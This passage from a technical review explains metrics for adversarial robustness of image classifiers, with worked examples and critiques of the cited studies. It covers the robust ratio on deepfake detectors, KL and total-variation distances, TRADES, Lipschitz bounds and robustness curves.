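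The evaluator needs only one attack per picture for the whole table, because the stored shifts can be compared with any number of tolerances. But changing ε requires new attacks.

As with robust accuracy, an exact ratio would need a proof for each picture, which is realistic only for very small networks. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025), the verification tool Marabou always produced a definite answer, but the networks had a single layer of ten neurons.

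### What the curve over tolerances shows

The robust ratio, plotted against the tolerance b, is the cumulative distribution of the shift. For example, its height at b = 0.1 is the share of pictures with a shift of 0.1 or less. The curve reaches one half at the median shift, which is 0.03 for A and 0.40 for B.

The area above the curve is the mean shift:

mean shift = area between the curve and the line at height 1, from b = 0 to b = 1

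Picture 4 of model A shows why. It counts as unstable at every tolerance below 0.55, so it adds a strip 0.55 long and a quarter high to the area above the curve. The other three add strips of the same height with lengths 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05. The four strips have a total area of (0.02 + 0.03 + 0.05 + 0.55)/4 = 0.1625, which is the average of the four shifts. For model B, the same calculation gives (0.35 + 0.40 + 0.43 + 0.55)/4 = 0.4325.

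If the evaluator plots tolerances only up to 0.2, the curve loses part of this information because every larger shift counts as 0.2. The areas shrink to 0.075 for A and 0.2 for B. B's curve would stay at zero across the whole plot, so readers couldn't tell whether B moves by 0.21 or by 0.9.

The curves of two models can also cross. Take a model C whose probability starts at 0.95 and falls to 0.83 on all four pictures. It keeps every label, so its robust accuracy is 1, higher than A's, and its mean shift of 0.12 is smaller than A's. But at b = 0.1 C's robust ratio is zero and A's is 0.75, because each of C's shifts is slightly larger than the tolerance. At b = 0.12 C's ratio rises to 1, above A's. An author can therefore make either model look better by choosing which single tolerance to report, which is a good reason to print the curve, or at least the mean shift beside the ratio.

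### The experiment with deepfake detectors

Lyu and colleagues tried the measure on deepfake detectors, which classify pictures or videos of faces as real or manipulated. The measure suits these detectors because people often act on the probability they produce. According to *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a deployed detector produces a risk score that leads to an action such as human review, a takedown or a posting ban. For example, a platform might remove videos that score above 0.9 and send others that score above 0.6 to a reviewer. If a fake video's score fell from 0.95 to 0.70, the video would stay online until someone reviewed it, even though the detector would still label it "fake".

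The experiment covered three detectors, which Lyu and colleagues chose for their performance in initial tests and their low energy use. Meso4 and Meso4Inception are compact networks from 2018 designed to find forged faces in video, and ResNet34 is a general image network with 34 layers.

The pictures came from the public collections UADFV, FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF-v2. The image set has 7,680 faces of African-American, Caucasian and Asian men and women. Each of these six groups has 640 real and 640 fake pictures. The video set has five two-second clips, apparently for each group, which would make 30 in all.

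The three attacks were PGD; the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one large step instead of many small ones; and the Carlini and Wagner attack, which looks for a small perturbation that produces a wrong label. Lyu and colleagues computed the robust accuracy of each detector, as well as its robust ratio at tolerances from 0 to 0.2 in steps of 0.01.

Their figure has one panel for images and one for videos. The tolerance is on the horizontal axis, with the robust ratio on the left-hand scale and robust accuracy on the right-hand one. They report that robust accuracy was similar for all three detectors and all three attacks, on both images and videos, while the robust ratio differed between detectors and depended strongly on the tolerance.

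Some of that was inevitable, because a larger tolerance can only add stable pictures, so every such curve rises or stays level. The main finding is the difference between detectors at the same tolerance, which confirms on trained networks what models A and B illustrate. Chance is unlikely to explain any large gap on the images. If the 7,680 pictures were independent, the sampling error of a share would be at most about 1.1 percentage points in either direction. The true error is probably somewhat larger, because the source collections consist of videos and several pictures may come from the same clip.

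How much the finding matters depends on the level of robust accuracy at which the detectors were similar, and the text gives no values. A margin above 2b, which with two classes means a confidence above 0.5 + b, protects the label of a stable picture. So every stable picture either keeps the right label under attack, was wrong from the start, or had a clean confidence of at most 0.5 + b. This gives an upper limit:

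robust ratio at b ≤ robust accuracy + clean error rate + share of pictures labelled correctly with a clean confidence of at most 0.5 + b

*Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content* (2025) shows how low the limit can be. D3, the strongest existing detector in the study, fell from 83.90% accuracy to 1.75% under PGD with ε = 8/255. The robust accuracy and the clean error rate add up to 17.85%, so D3's robust ratio at b = 0.1 could exceed that only if some of its correct answers had a confidence of 0.6 or less before the attack. Probably few did, because the study describes D3 as confident before the attack. The attack swapped its scores for real and fake pictures.

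When an attack destroys nearly all accuracy, the robust ratio at small tolerances can add little. Any ratio that remains can reflect how hesitant or wrong the detector was before the attack. The ratio adds the most when the attack leaves many labels unchanged.

The videos had lower robust ratios than the images, and their curves were closer to straight lines. Lyu and colleagues suspect that the attacks perturbed the videos frame by frame, so the effect built up gradually, but they did not test this. A straight line means that each extra 0.01 of tolerance adds about the same number of stable videos, so the shifts are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, which could happen for many reasons. With 30 videos, each one changes the ratio by 3.3 percentage points, which is too coarse to determine much about the shape of the curve.

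### Tolerance is not perturbation size

In the study's formulas, the tolerance b limits the change in the output and ε limits the change in the input. The study varies b and gives no value for ε, but its wording confuses the two. The summary refers to "tolerance (perturbation) levels", and the description of the experiment treats varying the tolerance as a way to measure the response to "different perturbation magnitudes". The study also uses δ for both the perturbation and the tolerance, and calls the tolerance "proportional to the bound" without giving the factor. A reader who mistakes the horizontal axis for perturbation size would conclude that the detectors become more robust as the attack grows stronger.

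The confusion also affects the practical advice. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the curves can help people choose a model for applications ranging from noisy clinical data to carefully curated benchmarks. But noisier scans mean larger changes to the input, which ε represents. The right b depends on how people use the probability, so a hospital with very noisy scans may still need a very small b.

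Choosing b is hard even for someone who knows how people will use the output. If the hospital refers a case to a doctor when confidence drops below 0.8, a picture at 0.95 can lose 0.15 before it is referred, but a picture at 0.82 can lose only 0.02, so no single tolerance fits both. When the threshold is fixed in advance, it is simpler to count the pictures that an attack pushes across it. The robust ratio is more useful when the threshold is unknown, or when the probability feeds into a further calculation, such as the price of a loan.

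The choice of norm is also unclear. The definition limits the Euclidean norm, but Huang (2022), in *Towards Certification of Deep Learning*, describes FGSM as changing all pixel values in one step under a limit on the maximum norm. The two limits allow very different perturbations. A change of 8/255 in every value has a Euclidean norm of about 1.74 in a CIFAR-10 picture and about 13.9 in a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels. Without ε and a norm for each attack, nobody can repeat the experiment exactly or compare its ratios with those of another study.

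### What an ordinary attack misses

A robust ratio measured with attacks is an upper bound, as robust accuracy is, because a stronger attack may find a larger shift. The ratio has the additional problem that ordinary attacks aren't designed to find the largest shift.

PGD with the cross-entropy loss lowers the probability of the true class. This search also suits the ratio when a picture starts out correct at 0.95, since the probability can rise by at most 0.05. For an uncertain picture, it may miss a larger shift upward. Suppose a detector gives a fake picture a probability of 0.55 of being fake. PGD lowers this to 0.47, a shift of 0.08, and stalls. Another perturbation of the same size would have raised the probability to 0.80, a shift of 0.25. At b = 0.1, the evaluator wrongly counts the picture as stable. PGD can also miss larger shifts for pictures that start out wrong, because it lowers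 the true class's probability further when there may be much more room for it to rise.

Attacks that look for the smallest harmful perturbation also distort the ratio. Huang's slides describe an early attack of this type, L-BFGS, which minimises the Euclidean norm of the perturbation while making the network give a chosen wrong label. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a similar aim, and in its usual setting it stops just past the border between two classes. With two classes, the attacked probability then lies close to 0.5 for any model, so the shift is roughly the clean confidence minus 0.5. A picture at 0.95 gets a shift of 0.45, and a picture at 0.60 gets 0.10. If such an attack succeeds on every picture, the robust ratio at b = 0.1 is the share of pictures with a clean confidence of about 0.6 or less. A detector with low clean confidence would therefore look more stable than one with high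 clean confidence, regardless of how far their probabilities could move within ε.

Failed attacks also inflate the ratio. When the gradient is zero, FGSM leaves the picture unchanged, so the picture counts as stable even at a tolerance of b = 0.

A better procedure would attack each picture twice, once to lower the probability and once to raise it, and keep the larger shift. Emde and colleagues search in both directions but accept only perturbations that preserve the label, a restriction the robust ratio would have to drop. Pooling several attacks, as AutoAttack does, and keeping the largest shift also helps.

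The differences between the three detectors may still be real. But a stronger search would lower all three curves, perhaps by unequal amounts, and that could change the order of the detectors.

### Rises in confidence and wrong answers

Step 3 ignores the sign of the change, so a rise counts as much as a fall. If a detector's score for a fake video rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the detector has become more certain of the right answer, but at b = 0.1 the video still counts against it. Someone who cares only about lost confidence can instead count only falls in the probability of the true class. But rises matter on the platform with the 0.9 threshold. If an attacker pushes the score of a real video from 0.80 to 0.95, the platform removes it without human review. The detector had already mislabelled the video, but a reviewer might have corrected the mistake.

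That example also shows that because the robust ratio ignores correctness, a detector gets credit for keeping a wrong answer, as it does under standard robustness. Lyu and colleagues offer the ratio as a complement to robust accuracy, not as the only measure for ranking models. But the two percentages together still don't show how many pictures meet both conditions. If a detector has a robust accuracy of 60% and a robust ratio of 60%, the overlap could be anywhere from 20% to 60% of the test set.

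Research on patch attacks, in which the attacker alters one region of a picture, has a similar pair of measures. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports certified accuracy, which leaves out wrong predictions, and a certified ratio, which counts every picture with a guarantee, right or wrong. It also reports the share of wrong predictions for which the system gives no alert. An evaluator using the robust ratio could likewise count correct and incorrect stable pictures separately without running the model again, since the attack has already supplied the probabilities and the test set supplies the labels. A separate count of the incorrect ones would be useful because a check for sudden changes in probability will never flag them.

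### Later work

The evidence for the robust ratio is thin. *Is it the model or the metric* is an extended abstract for the 2025 Northern Lights Deep Learning Conference. It covers three detectors and has one figure and no table of values. The image set is balanced across six demographic groups, but the results don't compare them. Lyu and colleagues left for future work a comparison with related measures, such as the average confidence of a class under attack. No one seems to have published a replication or later use of their ratio.

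*When AUC Misleads* (Nguyen, Radoi and colleagues, 2026) also looks beyond labels in deepfake detection, for detectors applied to data from new sources. The usual score is the AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks fake samples above real ones over all thresholds. The paper's Cross-AUC combines the average AUC across sources with a measure of how polarised the predictions are. It tests a detector on data from new sources instead of attacked data, so it cannot confirm or refute the results of Lyu and colleagues.

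The detectors have also changed. *LOGER* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) took second place among 94 teams in a 2026 challenge on robust deepfake detection. It uses an ensemble of large pretrained vision models that examine both the whole picture and small patches of it. An ensemble that averages its members' probabilities may well have smaller shifts than a single compact network like Meso4, but nobody appears to have measured its robust ratio.

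## Distances between output distributions, and change per unit of perturbation

At a tolerance of 0.1, the robust ratio counts shifts of 0.11 and 0.9 the same way. The mean shift reflects the difference in size, but it covers only one class. When there are more than two classes, an evaluator can instead compare all the output probabilities before the attack, p, with those after it, q.

### Three distances for one picture

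For K classes, where c is the class predicted before the attack:

- change in predicted-class probability = |p_c − q_c|
- total variation distance = ½ × (|p_1 − q_1| + … + |p_K − q_K|)
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence = p_1 × ln(p_1/q_1) + … + p_K × ln(p_K/q_K)

Suppose a network labels a picture "cat" with a confidence of 0.60, and an attack changes the label to "dog", also with a confidence of 0.60:

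| Class | Before (p) | After (q) | Change | p × ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.60 | 0.35 | −0.25 | 0.3234 |
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.30 | −0.2079 |
| Frog | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.0693 |

The top probability is the same before and after, so logging only confidence would not reveal the change. The probability of cat, the original prediction, has fallen by 0.25. The total variation distance is (0.25 + 0.30 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.30. The KL divergence is the sum of the last column, 0.185.

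Total variation is the easiest of these to interpret because it is the largest change in the probability of any class or group of classes. If a classifier chooses among ten diagnoses and a hospital treats three of them as urgent, the combined probability of those three can't have changed by more than the total variation distance. With only two classes, the distance equals the absolute change in the probability of the originally predicted class.

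KL divergence depends on the ratios between probabilities, so a class that falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds 0.046 to the KL divergence but only 0.005 to the total variation distance. The divergence has no upper limit, and it is infinite if a class drops from a positive probability to zero. It also depends on the order of the lists, and swapping p and q in the example gives 0.193. Pinsker's inequality connects the divergence to the tolerances of the robust ratio, since total variation never exceeds the square root of half the KL divergence. A divergence of 0.02 or less therefore guarantees that no probability has moved by more than 0.1.

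### The largest divergence within ε

To score a model, an evaluator has to search each picture's surroundings for the perturbation with the largest distance. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness*, did this with KL divergence and took the reciprocal, so that a higher score means a more stable model:

score(x) = 1 / (largest KL divergence between P(x) and P(x + δ) for norm(δ) ≤ ε)

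They maximize the divergence itself by gradient ascent. Unlike PGD with the cross-entropy loss, this search can find large rises in confidence as well as large falls.

Yu and colleagues compute P by dividing the logits by the largest absolute value among them, adding 1 to each, and dividing the results by their sum. They avoid softmax because of what they call the reparameterisation problem. Multiplying the weights and biases of the last layer by 100 has the same effect as a temperature of 0.01, which leaves every label the same but drastically changes the divergence between softmax outputs. With their method, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.444, 0.333 and 0.222, and so do logits of 200, 100 and 0. The table shows the effect on two versions of a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10.

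| Network and type of score | Original | Last layer × 100 | Last layer ÷ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, softmax | 0.96 | 0.012 | 1,677.8 |
| Adversarial training, softmax | 39.6 | 5.33 | 377,443.3 |
| Ordinary training, normalised | 58.3 | 59.5 | 57.9 |
| Adversarial training, normalised | 182.5 | 183.1 | 177.4 |

Dividing the ordinary network's last layer by 100 would make it look 40 times as stable as the original adversarially trained network when stability is measured on softmax outputs, but it would barely change the normalised scores.

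However, adding 10 to every logit changes the normalised values from 0.444, 0.333 and 0.222 to 0.348, 0.333 and 0.319, even though the label and softmax probabilities stay the same. Divergences between values this close together tend to be small. The normalised values also aren't the probabilities a user receives, so the score can't be used to tell whether a case would cross a referral threshold. Averaging reciprocals also gives stable pictures much more weight. Two pictures with divergences of 0.001 and 1 score 1,000 and 1, so the average depends almost entirely on the stable one. Reporting the divergence itself would avoid this.

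Yu and colleagues tested networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, with accuracy under 30 steps of PGD and under 30 steps of an attack that uses the Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares logits directly:

| Network | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary training | 0.1% | 0.0% | 58.3 |
| Small network, defensive distillation | 72.3% | 0.0% | 60.5 |
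| Small network, gradient inhibition | 79.7% | 0.1% | 70.0 |
| Small network, adversarial training | 39.6% | 38.7% | 182.6 |
| ResNet18, adversarial training | 44.3% | 43.1% | 162.7 |
| DenseNet, adversarial training | 39.1% | 38.8% | 142.4 |

Distillation and gradient inhibition are defences that shrink the gradient of the cross-entropy. This makes PGD fail, so the two networks that use them look more robust than the adversarially trained ones. The score correctly places both near the undefended network, probably because it bypasses the softmax, but so does accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner loss. The result is good evidence against relying on PGD alone, a problem that AutoAttack has since largely solved, and weaker evidence that the score adds information beyond a well-measured robust accuracy.

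Yu and colleagues present the score as a uniform measure for networks of different designs. In their results, however, the small network scores higher than ResNet18 despite being less accurate under both attacks. Its outputs may actually change less, or the normalisation may affect the two designs differently, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Confidence in the true class and in the adversarial class

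Older evaluation suites measured confidence after successful attacks. Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021) included three such measures among the 23 in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*. The average confidence of the adversarial class is the mean probability of the wrong label that the attack produced, and the average confidence of the true class is the mean probability of the correct label. Noise tolerance estimation is the gap between the wrong label's probability and the highest probability among the other classes. If the picture in the three-class example really shows a cat, the three values are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.25, respectively.

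All three measures are averages over the pictures on which the attack succeeded. For models A and B from the four-picture example, that leaves only picture 4, where both give the true class 0.40 and the wrong one 0.60. The measures are therefore identical for A and B, even though the models behave very differently on the other three pictures. They can still show how confident a model is when it fails, which matters to someone hoping to catch errors with a confidence threshold. Guo and colleagues found that when attacks succeeded, adversarially trained networks still gave wrong labels high confidence and true ones low confidence. Comparing models also requires care because each model fails on a different set of pictures, and the set usually shrinks as robustness improves.

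Some other measures in the framework come from DEEPSEC, a testing platform with 16 attacks and 13 defences. One of them, classification output stability, compares the outputs of a defended and an undefended network on the same unaltered picture. Guo and colleagues found larger differences for robust networks and interpreted them as lower stability on unaltered pictures, but a network can differ from its undefended version and still be very stable under perturbation. Robust networks also tend to be less confident, so some difference is expected.

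Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, objected that the platform tested defences with attacks built against undefended networks, used faulty implementations, and averaged over attacks instead of taking the most effective one. Each of these errors would also distort measures of confidence. For example, a picture designed to fool one network may hardly change the outputs of another.

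### TRADES: divergence as a training penalty

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built a training method on the distance between clean and attacked outputs. They first split a classifier's robust error, the share of pictures that an attacker can get it to mislabel, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

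Natural error is the share of unaltered pictures that the classifier mislabels. Boundary error is the share that it labels correctly but that lie within ε of a border between classes. One CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 84.92% on unaltered pictures and 56.61% under PGD, so its natural error was 15.08% and its robust error was 43.39%. The difference, 28.31%, was its boundary error.

Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the training loss. In the usual form, which *SORA* (2026) writes out with KL divergence, the loss for a picture x with label y is

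−ln p_y(x) + β × (largest KL divergence between p(x) and p(x + δ) for norm(δ) ≤ ε)

The weight β sets the balance, and a common choice for CIFAR-10 is 6. At every training step, PGD searches for the perturbation with the largest divergence, usually in ten iterations. The search has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the picture, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero on the picture itself, so the gradient there is zero too. The penalty doesn't use the true label, so TRADES can also train a model for stability on unlabelled pictures.

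A larger β increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack from 26.53% to 50.64% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%. An extremely large β would favour a network that ignores its input, like the classifier that labels every image "cat".

Ordinary adversarial training has no such penalty; its loss depends only on the probability of the true class on the attacked picture. Take two networks on a two-class problem. Network D gives the true class a probability of 0.95, which falls to 0.80 under attack. Network E gives it 0.80 with or without the attack. The adversarial training loss is −ln 0.80, or 0.22, for both. With β = 6, the TRADES loss is 0.62 for D and 0.22 for E, so TRADES favors E, although D gives the true class at least as high a probability both with and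 without the attack.

TRADES trains a network partly to lower this KL divergence, which affects any comparison between networks trained with and without it. A low divergence for a TRADES network partly confirms that training achieved its goal, and it may come from lower confidence on clean pictures, as it does for E. An evaluator should therefore report clean confidence alongside the divergence and use a stronger search than the ten-step one used in training. A measure that was not the training target, such as accuracy under AutoAttack, is better independent evidence.

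KL divergence may also be poorly suited to datasets with many classes. *THAT* (2021) argues that the many classes with probabilities near zero dominate the penalty, although users normally ignore them. In Guo and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a TRADES network had a clean accuracy of only 40.6%, compared with 74.2% for one with PGD-based adversarial training. The gap fits the argument, but the choice of training settings could also explain it.

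### How steeply the output changes

A distance measured at a single ε doesn't show how quickly the output changed as the perturbation grew. Suppose two networks each change a probability by 0.30 within 8/255, one evenly over the whole range and the other entirely within the first 1/255. Dividing each change by the size of the perturbation over which it happens gives slopes of 9.6 and 76.5. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest such slope around a picture, or equivalently the smallest L for which Lipschitz robustness holds there.

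Definitions of change per unit of perturbation differ in which points they compare. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) compares the original picture with each perturbed one, while *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) compares any two points in the region. If an output stays flat up to a distance of 0.030 from the original picture and then rises by 0.30 between 0.030 and 0.031, the slope is 9.7 when measured from the picture but 300 when measured between the two points on either side of the rise.

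To estimate the slope, Yang and colleagues divide the sum of the absolute changes in all outputs by the maximum norm of the perturbation. They search for the largest ratio for each test picture with ten gradient steps of size ε/5, then average over the pictures. The result for each picture is a lower bound, because the search may miss a steeper point. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 and for Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes, at ε = 0.005.

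| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% | 425.71 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient regularisation | 80.74% | 21.32% | 28.53 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES (β = 1) | 84.96% | 43.66% | 28.01 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES (β = 6) | 84.46% | 48.58% | 13.05 |
| Restricted ImageNet, ordinary | 93.47% | 7.89% | 32,228.51 |
| Restricted ImageNet, adversarial | 90.33% | 82.25% | 287.97 |
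| Restricted ImageNet, TRADES (β = 3) | 90.75% | 82.28% | 396.67 |
| Restricted ImageNet, TRADES (β = 6) | 88.92% | 82.13% | 200.90 |

Robust networks generally have much smaller slopes than ordinary ones, but two networks can match on either slope or accuracy under attack and still differ on the other. The last three networks have almost the same accuracy under attack, but the steepest has nearly twice the slope of the flattest. On CIFAR-10, gradient regularisation and TRADES with β = 1 produce almost equal slopes, yet the TRADES network is about twice as accurate under attack. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) reports a similar case on CIFAR-100, where the method with the best accuracy on worst-case images had a relatively large slope.

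These measurements almost certainly use raw scores rather than probabilities. Absolute changes in probabilities add up to at most 2, so a slope of 32,228 would require the entire change to happen within a distance of 0.00006, far less than one step of the search. Some of the gap between 201 and 397 may therefore reflect only the scale of the scores.

In principle, a classifier can have a small slope without losing accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 training pictures from different classes are at least 0.212 apart in the maximum norm, about seven times the usual ε. They proved that when classes are separated like this, a function with a limited slope can label everything correctly, even after perturbations of up to half the separation. The function in the proof calculates the distance from an input to each class, which requires knowing every possible picture in each class, so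 the proof doesn't show how to train such a network.

### Upper bounds, and why they are loose

A guarantee needs an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, because a search that misses the steepest point makes the network look safer than it is. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) showed that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a proof that approximating it within any constant factor is NP-hard for three-layer networks.

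Tight bounds on the Lipschitz constant are still possible for small networks. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) bound the constant near one picture by solving a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can handle, and add a test that can confirm when the bound is exact. The program becomes too large with hundreds of ReLU units, so they first replace the network with a smaller one that behaves identically near the picture.

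Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a bound that holds everywhere and takes little computation. This assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. Consider a layer that doubles the horizontal direction and halves the vertical, followed by one that does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4. With ten such pairs, the true constant is still 1 and the product is over a million. A guaranteed radius calculated from that product would be a million times too small. A global bound must also cover steep regions far from any real picture.

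In their October 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues describe the alternative of building networks whose layers each have a constant of at most 1, so that the product is also at most 1. Designers can encourage this with a penalty during training, construct the weights so that they always satisfy the limit, or use an optimiser that never leaves the set of permitted weights. The tutorial compares such a network with an ordinary ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 picture. The ResNet's margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07. The other network had a margin of only 0.34, but because its slope was limited, its guaranteed radius was about 0.24, more than three times that distance.

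The method doesn't yet work well for transformers, the design behind most language models. Standard attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other, so their slope grows without limit as the input grows, and no global constant bounds it. Variants with a finite constant exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guaranteed radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

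Even a built-in bound can be wrong if the constant is miscalculated. The power method, commonly used to calculate a layer's constant, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an L that is too small and a guaranteed radius that is too large. In one case the tutorial cites, flaws in a certification program led it to certify a model as robust on 98.42% of the MNIST test pictures at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. Gram iteration, a newer method, approaches the constant from above, so stopping early gives a smaller radius that is still valid.

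## Following a model as the perturbation grows

A guaranteed radius applies to one picture. To see how a whole model fails as perturbations grow, an evaluator can find the distance from each test picture to the nearest input the model gets wrong, then plot the share of pictures that fail at or below each perturbation size. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) introduced this plot, called the robustness curve. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) used it to compare trained networks.

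### The curve and how to estimate it

For a classifier and a chosen norm, the robustness curve is

R(ε) = share of test pictures for which some perturbation δ with norm(δ) ≤ ε produces a wrong label

At ε = 0 the curve equals the clean error, and it never falls as ε grows. At every other ε it equals one minus the robust accuracy, so a leaderboard figure gives a single point on it. For example, the curve for the network with 73.71% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 passes through 26.29% there.

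Exact distances would require proofs, so Risse and colleagues instead used two attacks, Carlini–Wagner for the Euclidean norm and PGD for the maximum norm. An attack that searches for the smallest harmful perturbation gives one distance per picture, which is enough to draw the whole curve. If the smallest perturbation it finds for a picture is 5/255, the picture counts as robust at 4/255 and as a failure at 6/255. The attack may have missed a smaller perturbation, so the measured curve is a lower bound on the true curve.

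### Rankings that cross

Risse and colleagues compared five small CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture. KW, a method by Wong and Kolter, trains on a provable bound on the worst-case loss. MMR pushes the borders between classes away from the training images, either for one norm, combined with adversarial training, or for several norms at once. The table gives the robust error in the maximum norm, so lower is better.

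| Training | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| KW | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| MMR with adversarial training | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| MMR, several norms | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training is the best of the four robust methods at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. It is last by only one percentage point, but it goes from five points ahead of KW to nineteen behind. All three perturbation sizes are common in the literature, so an author could have picked any of them without raising suspicion.

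No fixed set of test sizes rules out such reversals. Risse and colleagues proved that for any two finite sets of sizes with no member in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier is better at every size in the first set and the other at every size in the second. The proof puts the data on a number line. Suppose that all points of class 0 lie to the left of 0, all points of class 1 lie to the right of 10, and there is nothing in between. One classifier has its border at 0 and the other at 10, so both are perfect on unaltered data. Only class 0 is close to the first border and only class 1 is close to the second, which means that the distances to each border can be chosen independently. Take three points of class 0 at distances 0.5, 2.5 and 2.5 from the first border, and four points of class 1 at distances 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5 from the second:

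| Perturbation size | Errors, border at 0 | Errors, border at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| 2 | 1 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| 3 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| 4 | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

Which classifier is better changes at every step. The theorem shows only that such cases exist. Real data may not behave this way, so the CIFAR-10 results are a stronger reason for concern.

A curve can also reveal that a network has adapted to the perturbation size used in training. Risse and colleagues found a change of slope near ε = 0.1, the size used in training, in their MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks. They call this kink a possible sign of overfitting, and they did not report one for their CIFAR-10 or traffic-sign networks. Training can produce such a kink by moving the decision boundaries just past the required distance. In an extreme case, every picture would have its nearest mistake at 0.101, and the network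 would score perfectly at 0.1 and fail completely at 0.102.

In one survey of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three large conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 papers gave results for only one perturbation size, five used a handful of sizes, and five examined the whole range.

### Thirty defences in 2026

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured curves for 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet defences in four norms, using 1,000 images for each. When they ranked the defences with AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under the Euclidean norm, and all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two under the maximum norm. Defences can easily change places where their curves lie close together, so these counts probably exaggerate the practical difference. Under the maximum norm, they found only one pair whose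 order reversed beyond the standard ε.

The area under the curve of robust accuracy can be used to rank defences without choosing an ε. If the curve continues until it reaches zero, the area equals the average size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify a picture, counting pictures it already misclassifies as zero. For example, suppose these sizes are 0, 2 and 4 for three pictures. Robust accuracy is 2/3 up to size 2 and 1/3 from there to size 4, so the area is 4/3 + 2/3 = 2, which is also the average of the three sizes.

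Their Defense Optimality Index (DOI) divides a network's area by the area of an imaginary defence that is as robust on each picture as the best network in the pool. A DOI of 80% means that the network's average distance is 80% of what the pool could achieve if someone picked the best network for every picture. Adding a network to the pool can lower the scores of the others but cannot change their order. The table shows three pairs.

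| Setting and network | Robust accuracy at the standard ε | DOI |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm: Cui and colleagues | 67.9% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm: Gowal and colleagues | 66.7% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm: Wang and colleagues | 70.3% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm: Maini and colleagues | 58.9% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet, maximum norm: Rodriguez-Munoz and colleagues | 54.1% | 75.0% |
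| ImageNet, maximum norm: Chen and colleagues | 45.3% | 74.1% |

The Maini network is 11.4 points less accurate than the Wang network at the standard Euclidean size of 0.5, but its accuracy falls more slowly as the perturbation grows, and the areas under the two curves are almost the same. Which network is preferable depends on whether the user cares about perturbations much larger than 0.5. Rankings also depend on the norm. The Gowal network in the table ranks first under the maximum norm but in the bottom half under the other three.

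### From labels to margins

A robustness curve records when labels fail but not how close they came to failing earlier. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, a different team from the one behind the 23-measure framework, proposed adversarial hypervolume to fill this gap. It uses the margin of the true class in output probabilities. For each perturbation size z, an attack looks for the lowest margin it can reach, and any negative result counts as zero:

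m(z) = max(0, lowest margin of the true class for norm(δ) ≤ z)

adversarial hypervolume = area under m(z) from z = 0 to z = ε

The term "hypervolume" comes from multi-objective optimisation, the study of problems with competing goals. Here the attacker's goals are a small perturbation and a low margin. A perturbation is on the "adversarial frontier" if no other perturbation is at least as good on both goals and better on one. The hypervolume is the area beneath that frontier, averaged over the test pictures.

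Take two models, F and G, and one picture:

| Perturbation size | Lowest margin, F | Lowest margin, G |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

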